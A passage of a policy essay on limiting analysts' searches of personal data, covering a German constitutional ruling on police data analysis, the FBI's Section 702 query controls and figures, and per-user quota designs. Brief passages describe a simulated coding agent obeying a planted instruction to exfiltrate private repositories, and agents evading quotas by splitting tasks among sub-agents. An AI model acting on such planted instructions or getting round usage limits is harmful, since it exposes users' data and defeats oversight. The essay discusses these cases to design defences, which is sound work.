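This is a sound objection to punishing the AI user more severely for the same act, but controls serve a different purpose, because they apply before anybody knows who will misuse the system. A bank may let a cashier approve small payments alone but require a second signature from an executive who can move millions. Theft by either would be equally wrong, and the executive may be more trustworthy, but the bank would lose more if it misjudged her. The objection therefore defeats none of the four premises, though it does rule out the careless argument that stricter controls are justified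 because using AI makes snooping a worse kind of wrong.

German state governments made a related argument in defence of police data analysis. At the hearing, their representatives described it as the continuation of classical police work with "more power", according to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil rights group that brought the case. The case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search them together. Hamburg had not yet used its law. Hesse had bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and called it hessenDATA. It drew on three police databases, phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023, 1 BvR 1547/19 and 1 BvR 2634/20) records that 2,099 people had access and used the system in about 14,000 cases a year, or fewer than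 seven per user.

The court held both laws unconstitutional to the extent that they allowed analysis as a precaution against future crime. Its reasoning starts from the right to control the use of one's personal data, which German courts derive from the constitution and call the right to informational self-determination. Automated analysis of stored data interferes with that right for everyone whose data the system uses, even if the police collected each record lawfully.

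How serious the interference is depends partly on how the police obtained the data. The court's existing rule allows the authority that collected the data to reuse it if the task and the interests being protected are the same. To use it for a different purpose, the police must in principle be able to show that they could lawfully collect it afresh. Data from bugged homes or hacked computers is subject to stricter limits.

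Joining the records then adds a separate interference. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that analysis can produce new information about a person that no separate record contains, and can come close to a full profile. In the mosque example, no single source states the person's religion. Permission to hold each source therefore doesn't settle whether the police may combine them. The court also said that the risk of abuse, the margin of error, the likelihood of discrimination and the difficulty of retracing the software's links make an interference worse.

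The thresholds rise with the severity of the intrusion. They depend on whether there is an "identifiable danger" (*konkretisierte Gefahr*), which means roughly that specific facts indicate a particular threat, even if it is not yet imminent.

| What the law lets the analysis do | What can justify it |
|---|---|
| Intrude seriously, for example with unlimited data and methods | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or interests of similar weight |
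| Intrude less seriously | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interests are especially weighty |
| Reveal no more about people than the police could realistically find by slower manual work | Compliance with the limits on reusing data may be enough |

The Federal Constitutional Court placed the Hesse and Hamburg laws in the strictest category because they limited neither the data nor the methods. The laws would have allowed self-learning systems and open-ended searches, and let police create comprehensive profiles "with just one click". The technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available, but the court held that the requirements depend in principle on what the law permits. This is the strongest legal support for the premise that controls should depend on what someone can do, since the court judged the power before anyone had fully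 used it.

The support is incomplete, however, because the court was judging a police force's powers. Because it found most of the complaints inadmissible, it did not examine whether the procedural safeguards were adequate, including for self-learning systems. It did impose one control that resembles a per-user rule. Hesse could keep using its law until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only after a particularly serious crime, where similar crimes threatening life or the security of the state were likely to follow. In each case, someone had to confirm in writing that these conditions were met and the data was suitable. The order also excluded data from intrusive sources such as phone surveillance and undercover investigators.

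In June 2026, GFF still listed two further constitutional complaints as pending, one against rules in Bavaria and the other against rules in Hesse. A decision on them could show how far a legislature must narrow the data and methods before the lower thresholds apply. In *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found some of the federal police's powers to retain data incompatible with the same right. Limits on retention reduce the number of old records available for joining, although that case was not about automated analysis.

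An American appeals court also held, in *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), that searching the database of communications gathered under Section 702 is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment from gathering them. In 2025 the lower court in the same case ruled that a search for an American in that database requires a warrant, and neither ruling depended on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), which describes both rulings and argues for a statutory warrant requirement, acknowledges that they conflict with the position of the special court that oversees such surveillance.

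The lowest German threshold accommodates the "same wrong" objection. If a tool reveals nothing that the police could not realistically have found by hand, its speed alone does not call for the stricter thresholds. The test depends heavily on the word "realistically", because an officer could in theory read every report in the city, but no department would give her the years it would take.

The German test is also a better measure of how much the police learn about a person than of how many people one analyst can search for. An agent that looks up 3,000 addresses may find nothing about any of them that a clerk could not have found, but it lets one analyst misuse data about far more people. The case for limiting such searches has to rest on the cost arguments made by Surden and by Bankston and Soltani, which apply equally to searches run by a script.

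Matching controls to an analyst's reach does not require tightening every control. Hesse gave access only to specially trained officers and divided them into groups with different rights, which may reduce the number of misusers or what each can see. In the expected-harm model, an agency can offset greater reach by changing any of the other factors. It has reason to choose carefully, because a control that took up all the time the tool saved would restore the old balance but remove the reason to buy the tool.

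AI assistance alone is a weak reason to place extra restrictions on the detective investigating the burglary. When she asks an agent who owns one car and whether the owner appears in similar cases, she gets roughly what she would have found herself in a morning. The reason is much stronger if she can type one sentence and have the agent select three people from a city's repeat arrests and produce a dossier on each, because she would probably never have started that work without the tool.

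## The FBI's query rules and their results, 2019–2026

The best-documented controls on individual analysts' searches are the FBI's rules for one collection of intercepted messages. None of the tools was AI. Analysts entered search terms, and the software returned matching records. Between 2019 and 2024 the FBI added checks, including written reasons and approval by a lawyer, while officials counted the searches and auditors looked for errors. The closest parallel to an AI agent is the FBI's batch tool, which could turn one user action into thousands of queries.

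Most of the figures come from *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The office's staff interviewed 26 people and studied the year to 20 April 2025 in detail. They left judgments about individual searches to the department's National Security Division, whose lawyers audit FBI searches and report violations to a court.

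### Section 702 and the query standard

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's rules once a year, but no judge approves individual targets. The government may not target Americans, but the collection includes emails they exchange with targets. The law limits the FBI to material on targets relevant to its open, full national security investigations, so it received material on only about 3.67 per cent of targets in 2024. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff searched this material in the year after April 2024.

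A U.S. person query is a search with a term that is reasonably likely to identify a U.S. person, such as a name or an email address. According to a fact sheet from ODNI (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, U.S. persons include citizens, permanent residents, American corporations and some associations. With few exceptions, every FBI search of the material, whether for an American or a foreigner, must meet a three-part standard:

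- Purpose: the analyst must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence information.
- Justification: she must have specific facts that make the query reasonably likely to retrieve it.
- Design: she must tailor the query so that it does not return other information unnecessarily.

Suppose a foreign hacker's messages give an American phone number as a contact for stolen data. An analyst investigating the hacker would probably meet the standard if she searched for that number. She would not meet it if she searched for everyone at the contact's workplace to see whether anything suspicious turned up, because she would have no facts about most of them. Even a search for a misspelt name fails the standard, because the analyst has no facts about the term she typed.

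### How the FBI tightened its rules

Auditors found few problems in the programme's early years, but from about 2016 they reported a growing number of improper searches. Some FBI staff had fundamentally misunderstood the standard. Others ran large batches of searches under one shared reason, for example to vet a list of people for derogatory information, so one bad decision could produce many improper searches. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as the FBI applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court noted that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Counterterrorism Center already made their staff write down why they were searching for an American, but the FBI did not.

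In 2019, the FBI began asking analysts to give reasons for some searches. Analysts had to mark each search term as a U.S. person, a presumed U.S. person or neither. If they chose either of the first two, the system ran the search but hid the Section 702 content until they typed a reason or picked one from a menu. One menu option was that the person was the subject of an open investigation.

The menu did not prevent some of the worst searches on record. In 2020 and 2021 auditors reported batch searches on people arrested during the summer 2020 protests and on more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. They also reported searches on members of Congress and on people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol. In September 2021 the court doubted that choosing a menu entry met the FBI's own requirement for a written statement of facts.

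The FBI made three changes to its query rules in 2021. In June and August it began requiring analysts to opt in to searching Section 702 data on its two main search systems, one of which, DIVS, searched many datasets at once. Both systems had previously included that data unless the analyst opted out, so some analysts had searched intercepted messages without knowing it. In June the FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more queries. In the autumn it replaced the menu with a text box where analysts had to state the specific facts behind each U.S. person query.

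In March 2022 the FBI began requiring extra approval for sensitive searches. For example, an analyst who wanted to search for a politician or a journalist needed approval from the FBI's Deputy Director and a senior lawyer.

In September 2023, the FBI extended the approval rule to batches of any size and required analysts to enter their reasons before the search ran. Auditors had found that some analysts ran searches first and then used workarounds to read the results without giving a reason. The FBI also removed access to Section 702 data through DIVS that month.

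In April 2024 Congress wrote most of these rules into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The Act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every U.S. person query in advance, unless the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The FBI has so far let only lawyers give this approval. An analyst sends the lawyer a form, waits for approval, and then enters the lawyer's name and the date in the search system. The Act requires a lawyer's approval whenever staff use "batch job technology (or successor tool)", a phrase that might or might not cover an AI agent that runs its queries one after another.

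In June 2023, the FBI also adopted procedures that tie the controls to each analyst's own history. An analyst who negligently runs an improper search loses access until she has retrained. After a second incident within 24 months, a lawyer must approve all her searches for two weeks to a year. A third leads to a full review of whether she should keep her access. By November 2024, the FBI had adjudicated more than 800 matters and found negligence in six, and nobody had reached the second step.

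### Why the number of searches fell

The number of U.S. person queries fell by more than 99 per cent over four years. The figures through 2024 come from ODNI, as reproduced by the Inspector General. The 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

| Reporting year (December to November) | U.S. person queries | Main changes during the year |
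|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 852,894 | None (reasons by menu already in force) |
| 2020–21 | 2,964,643 | Data excluded by default; approval for batches of 100 or more; free-text reasons |
| 2021–22 | 119,383 | Approval for sensitive searches |
| 2022–23 | 57,094 | Penalties for negligence; approval for every batch; reasons before the search |
| 2023–24 | 5,518 | Approval for every U.S. person query |
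| 2024–25 | 7,413 | None |

In the first half of 2021, the FBI ran a large number of batch searches for one investigation into foreign hackers trying to compromise American infrastructure. Those searches account for the vast majority of the increase over the previous year, so 2019–20 is a fairer starting point than the peak.

Officials also changed how they count searches. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues that the FBI should need a warrant for these searches, reports a 2021 total of up to 3.4 million under the older method, which counted every search. The newer method comes closer to counting the people searched for. The table appears to use the newer method throughout, so the change in counting probably does not explain the fall.

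The changed default explains much of the first big drop. In April 2022 the surveillance court compared three months after the change with three months from earlier in 2021 and called the new default the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. The Inspector General also mentions the approval rule for large batches, which began at about the same time. Some of the queries that stopped were unintended searches of intercepted messages. Ending them protected Americans' privacy with little harm to investigations, but it did not require any analyst to show more restraint.

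The approval rule of 2024 cannot fully explain the last big drop in queries, from 57,094 to 5,518. The rule took effect on 20 April 2024, when more than a third of the reporting year had passed. Even if the FBI had run all 5,518 queries before that day, its pace would have been about 14,000 a year, a quarter of the previous year's total. The pace must therefore have fallen by around three-quarters or more before the rule took effect. The penalties of June 2023 and the several changes of September 2023 are more likely causes of that earlier fall, but they came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of any single reform.

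The National Security Division's counts of approved batch jobs, the FBI's term for batch queries, show a similar pattern:

| | March–May | June–August | September–November | December–February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 51 | 49 | 53 | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 33 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 2025 | 5 | | | |

FBI witnesses attributed at least some of this decline to the approval requirement. But batches had already become much rarer before September 2023, when the FBI extended the requirement to all of them. That same month, the FBI also removed Section 702 data from DIVS, where analysts had run the large batches of earlier years, so either change could explain why batches nearly disappeared that autumn. The counts also begin nine months after the first approval rule, so they don't show how common batches were without one.

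The evidence on errors within batches is stronger. From 2019 to 2021, auditors found tens of thousands of improper queries from batches. Since September 2023, they have reviewed every batch and found only two queries that failed the standard, although the FBI ran just 29 batches between then and May 2025.

### Fewer errors, and mostly small ones

Of the queries that the National Security Division reviewed, about 9.4 per cent failed the three-part standard in 2021, 3.1 per cent in 2022 and under 1 per cent in the year after April 2024. The FBI's own audit office found a similar improvement. In its sample of 2,159 queries from April 2020 to March 2021, 82 per cent met the standard, compared with 96 per cent in a sample of 558 queries from July 2021 to March 2022. These samples also included searches of material from older surveillance powers, so their figures do not match the division's exactly.

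The FBI's error rate fell roughly tenfold, while the number of searches fell about 150-fold between 2019–20 and 2023–24. Most of the reduction in improper searches therefore came from the FBI searching less, and only a small part from searching more carefully. Of the factors in the expected-harm model, the FBI most reduced the number of people each analyst reached.

For the year after April 2024 the Inspector General gives a full breakdown. The National Security Division reviewed all 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as U.S. person queries and found 127 that broke the rules, which makes a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. (The 9,089 include repeats of the same search, which is partly why the number is higher than ODNI's.)

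| What was wrong | Queries |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Query too broad, usually because the analyst left out an approved limit | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| Inadequate written reason | 3 |
| Media-related search without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 |

Only the 68 queries in the first three rows failed the standard itself. In 18 of them, or about one search in 500, the analyst lacked good grounds. In most of the others, a lawyer had approved the search, but the analyst then mistyped the approved term or forgot to apply a restriction, such as limiting the search to a certain type of case. Software that copied the approved query into the search box could prevent these errors, which advance approval cannot. Several witnesses asked for the approval forms to become part of the search system, but the system is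 too old to accommodate them.

Twenty-three of the 49 searches without a lawyer's approval took place in the first two months of the new rule. The FBI announced the rule by email on the day the Act passed, but took several months to change its systems to prompt for the approver's name.

No one knows how many bad searches the approvals prevented, because the FBI keeps no record of requests its Deputy Director turns down. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, recalled declining several sensitive searches, and another witness put the number at two or three. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI keep such records, but the FBI refused, arguing that doing so would take extra resources and would not protect anyone's privacy.

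All of these checks also depend on the label that the analyst gives the search. If she marks an American's email address as a foreigner's, the system requires no reason or approval, and the search is left out of the review of every U.S. person query. In 2021 auditors found more than 60,000 queries with labelling faults, most of them Americans marked as foreigners. In the year after April 2024 they found 66 such cases, about 0.6 per cent of the supposedly foreign searches they sampled. One analyst working from outdated guidance accounted for 37 of them. At least one earlier case was deliberate. One of the six employees whom the FBI found negligent had mislabelled an American to see the results without writing a reason.

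The FBI's record contains little evidence about analysts who snoop for private purposes, like Robert Josett in Costa Mesa. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI referred one employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct, over searches relating to the news media. Nearly all the other violations came from staff who were doing their jobs and had misread a rule or mistyped a name. The evidence is therefore more useful for judging whether controls reduce honest mistakes than whether they stop a jealous officer, who would have to invent a foreign intelligence reason for the search and might do so convincingly.

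### Fears of missed threats

Several FBI and National Security Division witnesses were highly concerned that the decline might mean analysts were no longer running searches they ought to run, and that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. Soon after the 2024 Act passed, Abbate wrote to the workforce to stress that the FBI had to identify threat information fully while complying with the law, and the division's lawyers now remind field offices to run the searches they need. The surveillance court viewed the decline more favourably in April 2024, observing that the decline by itself showed the FBI's searches were less intrusive than two or three years before.

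Witnesses offered three explanations for the decline:

- Writing a reason and filling in a long approval form takes effort.
- Analysts have "audit fatigue", because both the FBI's audit office and the National Security Division review every U.S. person query and may send questions about it weeks later.
- Analysts fear discipline, to the point that some call the penalties "FISA jail", after the initials of the surveillance Act.

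Many searches also return nothing, which makes the trouble harder to justify.

These explanations are plausible but second-hand. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, though they had heard of colleagues who were. Some analysts told the Inspector General's staff that answering auditors' questions was not a significant burden. Since June 2023, one mid-sized field office has gone beyond the rules by requiring a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches about foreigners. Staff there said that the lawyers could handle the work and that analysts liked having a record to protect them.

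Neither the FBI, the National Security Division nor the DOJ Office of the Inspector General has analysed why the number of searches fell. The Inspector General's review gives no example of a threat that the FBI missed because someone decided against a search. Such cases would be hard to find because a search that never happened leaves no entry in an audit log. The FBI could still learn something by sampling closed investigations and checking whether a Section 702 search would have met the standard and found anything useful. Without such a study, nobody can tell how many of the lost searches were accidents of the old default setting, how many were improper, and how many were worth making, which is the number needed to judge what the FBI lost because of the controls.

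### Searches that nobody counted

The totals for 2024 and 2025 leave out an unknown number of searches made with the "advanced filter function" in the FBI's main search system. An analyst could select a case file, or a phone number or email address under surveillance, and the system would list the "participants" who had been in contact with the target. The analyst could then choose a participant and read that person's messages with the target.

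Choosing an American participant had much the same effect as searching for that person's name, but the FBI had treated the choice as a way of narrowing results already on the screen. The system required no reason or approval and kept no record of the choice, so auditors had nothing to review.

The National Security Division's lawyers have no access to the system and learn about some of its features by watching FBI staff use it. They learned of the filter around August 2024 and concluded that using it counted as a query. Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian article relaying a WIRED investigation, reports that the department notified the court in February 2025 and the FBI shut down the filter in March. The FBI later restored a version that records each use and shows users the usual questions.

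The division thought most of the unrecorded searches would probably have met the query standard, because each narrowed an earlier search that should already have met it. That is reasonable, but nobody can check it without records. The 98.6 per cent compliance rate therefore applies only to searches that the FBI recognised and labelled as U.S. person queries. Just Security argues that the true totals for both years are unknown. Part of the increase to 7,413 in 2025 could come from searches of a kind that earlier counts missed, although no published figure confirms this.

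The problem may be wider than one filter. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved the programme for another year but objected to filtering tools that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use. The ruling is secret, so the public evidence is indirect. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* relies on two unnamed people and unclassified talking points, which state that the court found possible "deficiencies" in certain technical capabilities. The New York Times reported the court's central finding, that an analyst who narrows a foreign target's messages to those exchanged with one American is making a U.S. person query, and that the agencies must rebuild their tools accordingly. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm that finding.

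The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, concludes that the 2025 counts for the FBI, NSA and CIA are all incomplete. The government had until 13 September 2026 to release the ruling or a summary of it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the government had published neither by 27 October and that the Justice Department was appealing. A government fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling gave the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9 per cent and did not mention the court's findings.

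An AI tool could easily recreate this problem. An analyst could lawfully retrieve a foreign target's messages and then ask a language model what one American correspondent wrote, without typing the question into the search box. A rule that counts only searches made through the box would miss her question, just as the FBI's rules missed the filter.

### A weaker audit office and a lapsed law

The FBI created its Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 on the authority of Attorney General William Barr, who specified that an Assistant Director should lead it. The unit that audits national security searches never had enough staff. During the Inspector General's review, it had three full-time employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In March 2025 the office's staff learned that it would move into the FBI's Inspection Division and lose its Assistant Director. The Assistant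 Director resigned the next month, and an acting section chief took over. The contract that supplied half the unit's staff was due to end in 2026. When the Inspector General reported, the Justice Department had not yet approved the reorganisation, and it was too early to tell how it would affect the audits.

Despite its size, the office had built useful tools. One lets lawyers and managers see their staff's searches in nearly real time. Another, the Query Assistant, rates a search as low, medium or high risk before the analyst runs it. Its developers were exploring whether machine learning could help analysts write their reasons for a search. That might save time, but it would make a well-written reason weaker evidence that the analyst had thought about the search.

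The Inspector General recommended that the National Security Division keep reviewing every U.S. person query, because the FBI's office had neither the staff nor the legal expertise to take over. The department's duty to conduct these reviews under the 2024 Act was due to end by 20 April 2026. In its reply, the FBI promised to continue working with the division on them. The Inspector General declined to conclude from one good year that the problems were over, because earlier fixes had often fallen short.

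Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continued because the law allows it for as long as the court's yearly approval lasts, and the March 2026 approval runs until 17 March 2027. According to ODNI, the court reviews the querying procedures for each approval, so the FBI's search rules should also remain in force until then. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that some lawmakers feared companies would challenge their orders in court. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

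According to the latest available accounts, Congress had not renewed Section 702. Whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal remained undecided on 18 November, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a bill that the House passed in April and the Senate declined to take up in June. The bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve U.S. person queries, as they already do under FBI policy. It would also have added monthly ODNI reviews of every such query and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules.

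More than two dozen advocacy groups want to keep the renewal out of the defence bill so that Congress can debate a warrant requirement separately. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argue that reform is more urgent because AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data. Their proposed warrant requirement would apply to searches run with or without AI, and a judge would decide whether to allow them instead of an FBI lawyer.

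## Quotas on how much one user may search

Of the four controls, a quota most directly limits the extra searching that AI lets an analyst do. The evidence on quotas comes from designs for classified documents and statistical databases, and from an audit of police searches of Minnesota driver records. None of it involved AI-assisted analysts, although a few proposals from 2026 cover AI agents.

### What happens at the limit

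Agencies can respond in several ways when an analyst searches a lot:

- A hard cap refuses every search above a fixed number until the period ends.
- A rate limit controls speed, so the analyst can continue but has to wait.
- A review threshold lets the search go ahead and alerts a supervisor or auditor. A stricter version holds the search until someone approves it, as the FBI did from 2021 for batches of 100 or more queries.
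- A weighted budget gives each analyst a number of points and charges more of them for sensitive searches.

Suppose an analyst wants to look up 600 people. She finishes tomorrow under a hard cap of 300 a day, and in ten hours under a rate limit of 60 an hour. She can finish at once under a review threshold, but has to answer questions later. Under a weighted budget, when she finishes depends on which records she opens.

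A rate limit can also allow short bursts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a budget for AI agents that refills steadily up to a maximum. In any period, an agent can use no more than its starting balance plus what is added during that period. If a similar budget held 100 searches and refilled at 10 an hour, an analyst could run 100 searches immediately but no more than 180 in an eight-hour shift.

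### What to count

A quota on queries is the easiest kind to build, because search systems already log queries, but it is also the easiest for an AI agent to make meaningless. The invented figures below show three requests measured in different units.

| Request | Queries | People | Records | Sources joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns this car? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| List everybody in the city arrested more than twice in two years | 1 | 800 | 2,700 | 1 |
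| Prepare a full dossier on one man | 40 | 1 | 120 | 6 |

A cap of 20 queries a day would block the dossier but allow the list of 800 people. Lowering the cap to stop broad queries would mostly hurt analysts who ask narrow ones. An agent could also replace 40 narrow queries with two or three broad ones and pick out what it needs from the results, which would expose more people's records while using less of the quota.

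Counting people fits the expected-harm model better, but the agency has to decide when to count a person. If an agent reads 800 arrest histories and shows the analyst three, a count of the people on her screen would miss 797. The system must also match records that belong to the same person, and it will sometimes be wrong. Counting records measures how deeply an analyst looks into one person, though a one-line dispatch entry and a 200-page case file both count as one record. Counting the sources joined helps detect when an analyst is compiling a dossier, but she can evade it by searching each source separately and combining the answers in her own notes.

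Whatever unit a quota uses, an agent can divide a task among other agents. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make these sub-agents share their parent's budget. They also base deductions on all the access an agent holds at any moment, so that collecting permissions through many small requests uses at least as much of the budget as requesting them together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) extends the idea to a whole fleet of agents sharing one budget. Software outside the model sets the deductions, so a compromised agent cannot reduce its own. The equivalent for an analyst is to count everything that follows from her instruction against her quota.

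### The JASON group's risk tokens

In December 2004 JASON, a scientific panel advising the Pentagon, proposed a budget for access to classified documents. The panel found the existing rules so unwieldy that frustrated military staff often bypassed them (Washington Times, 2004). JASON wanted to measure the risk of each transaction instead of relying only on a document's classification. For example, showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy.

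The proposal measured that risk in tokens, which users spent to gain access. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, one token stood for the risk of letting an average employee with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. Riskier access required more tokens, the agency could renew the supply each year, and a user who needed more had to go to a manager. JASON aimed to raise risk to its "tolerable maximum (but no higher)" rather than minimise it (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2004).

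*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) divides the plan into three phases. The organisation first learns to quantify risk, then limits the risk it accepts for any single document, and finally limits the total risk across the organisation by issuing a fixed number of tokens.

In a made-up example, an analyst might receive 2,000 tokens a year and use one to view a document on screen for a day or five to get a paper copy. A thousand views and 200 copies would use up all the tokens. For personal records, an agency might require one token for a car's registration, three for a home address and 20 for a note about someone's health.

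Those token amounts are guesses. Molloy and colleagues reply that every access system depends on guesses about risk, and that tokens at least make those guesses explicit and limit total risk even if the estimates are inaccurate. But the system directly limits only tokens, so if an agency requires one token for an address when the harm justifies 50, its analysts can do 50 times as much damage with those tokens as it meant to accept.

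JASON also left open how to allocate the tokens. Molloy and colleagues suggest an internal market in which employees buy and sell them. In their simulations, the market balanced risk and benefit better than central allocation or a conventional clearance system. They assume that staff act rationally and that the organisation can measure the benefit of each access. A market is poorly suited to personal records, because an analyst who misuses searches could exceed his own limit by buying colleagues' unused tokens, and the people he searches for have no influence on the price.

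*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) proposes giving each user a budget. Users can open records outside their normal role, but doing so uses more of their budget, and a history of misuse reduces it. This caps the damage one employee can do in a period and prevents a large-scale "record dump". Salim and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for giving the most tokens to staff with the highest clearance, because a senior employee who turned dishonest could then do the most harm. The same concern applies to an agency that gives its AI-assisted analysts a large allowance simply because their tools can use it. Drawing on this earlier work, Parkinson and colleagues warn that when budgets expire, users may use up what is left before they lose it. In a police database, that would mean searching for people without needing to.

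Parkinson and colleagues point out that an AI agent can consider a price at every step without tiring, whereas people find constant budgeting a burden. An agent also does not fear audits, so the software must enforce the limit. No one has tested whether agents would choose cheaper searches when shown the prices.

In their simulated example, a coding agent reads a malicious instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. Each request uses more of the agent's budget than the last, and after the agent obtains eight of the user's 48 private repositories, it has too little left for another. When the budget runs out about ten minutes later, the agent loses access to all eight. A separate rule against combining private data with public posting prevents publication. The parameters were illustrative, but the example suggests that quotas are useful for containing an agent that makes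 many harmful requests in a short time.

### Privacy budgets for statistics

Differential privacy offers a more precise kind of budget for analysts who need statistics about a group. It is a mathematical standard that limits how much an answer can reveal about any one record, usually by adding random noise. Zhang and He (2023), in *DProvDB*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one record. A randomised method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible outputs O:

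**Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ**

If δ is zero, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and, usually, a noisier answer. δ is an allowance for exceeding that factor, and designers keep it small. The privacy budget is the total ε and δ that the system allows before it rejects further questions.

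Under the composition rule, the losses add up. If one answer satisfies (ε₁, δ₁) and another satisfies (ε₂, δ₂), the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂).

Suppose an analyst has a privacy budget of ε = 1, with δ = 0. She uses 0.4 on burglary arrests by district, 0.4 on arrests by age and 0.2 on arrests by month. That exhausts the budget, so the system refuses her next question. Any combination of answers to the three questions is at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely with a given man's record in the database as without it. An agent that asked the questions for her would use the same amount of the budget. It could then summarise the answers any number of times, because reworking a private answer causes no further privacy loss.

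Individual privacy budgets become complicated when analysts share results. If one analyst gets a count at a privacy loss of 0.5 and another gets the same count at 0.3 with fresh noise, their combined loss could reach 0.8. Zhang and He's system, DProvDB, avoids this by creating one noisy answer at the 0.5 level, then adding more noise to it for the analyst with the smaller budget. The noisier answer reveals nothing beyond the first, so the loss stays at 0.5 even if the two collude. The system keeps a table of what each analyst has learned from each set of statistics, and refuses any query that would exceed the limit for that analyst, that set or the whole database.

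Zhang and He report that DProvDB answered queries more usefully and divided the budget more fairly than the systems they compared it with. They built it for statistical queries. It would not help the detective with the burglary, because differential privacy hides the details of individual records, which she needs. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, even a yes-or-no answer about whether one man is in a file could be right at most about 73 per cent of the time, if it must be equally reliable whether or not he is there. An agency could still use such a budget for analysts who study crime patterns, while giving them no access to names.

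### Setting a cap for 1,000 analysts

Suppose an agency with 1,000 analysts caps the number of different people each analyst can search for in a day. The median analyst searches for 30 people a day, but a few search for far more. Assume the daily counts follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their natural logarithms form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. The 99th percentile is then 30 × e^2.326, or about 307 people.

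| Cap set at | People per day | Honest analysts stopped each day | Improper searches a misuser could add in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 155 | 50 | 31,250 |
| 99th percentile | 307 | 10 | 69,250 |
| 99.9th percentile | 659 | 1 | 157,250 |

The last column is for a hypothetical misuser who also does 30 honest searches a day and never improperly searches for the same person twice in a day. Under the 99th-percentile cap, he has 277 searches to spare. In one year he could run nearly three times as many improper searches as Zachary Klein, the Texas officer, ran in about two years.

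A cap that stops ten honest analysts a day causes 2,500 stoppages a year. If heavy days fall on analysts at random, about 92 per cent of staff will hit the cap at least once in the year. If the same ten specialists always have the heaviest workload, the cap will stop them every day and no one else. An agency should find out which pattern it has before setting the cap, because in the second case the specialists need a different allowance.

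A monthly cap can be tighter than a daily one. If heavy days are random, lighter days partly offset them over a month of 21 working days, so a cap at the 99th percentile of monthly totals would be only about 2,000 people, compared with the 6,447 that 21 daily caps would allow. A misuser who added 100 people a day would rarely hit the daily cap but would exceed the monthly one. This advantage disappears if the same people are heavy users every month.

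Introducing AI would change these percentiles. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 analysts get an agent, and their median rises to 3,000 people a day with the same spread. If the agency recalculates a single cap for everybody, the 99th percentile rises to about 10,800. Almost everyone the cap stops will be an AI-assisted analyst, and someone misusing the system by hand will have a limit 35 times as high as before.

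One way to avoid this is to set limits by type of task. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, groups earlier runs into task categories and sets behavioural thresholds at a chosen quantile of those runs. In its tests, agents made more tool calls and used more text when an attacker had planted instructions in material they read, and the differences from ordinary runs were largest among the most extreme runs. An analyst who asks an agent for his former wife's address may leave no such sign, since the agent is working normally.

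### What Minnesota's auditors found

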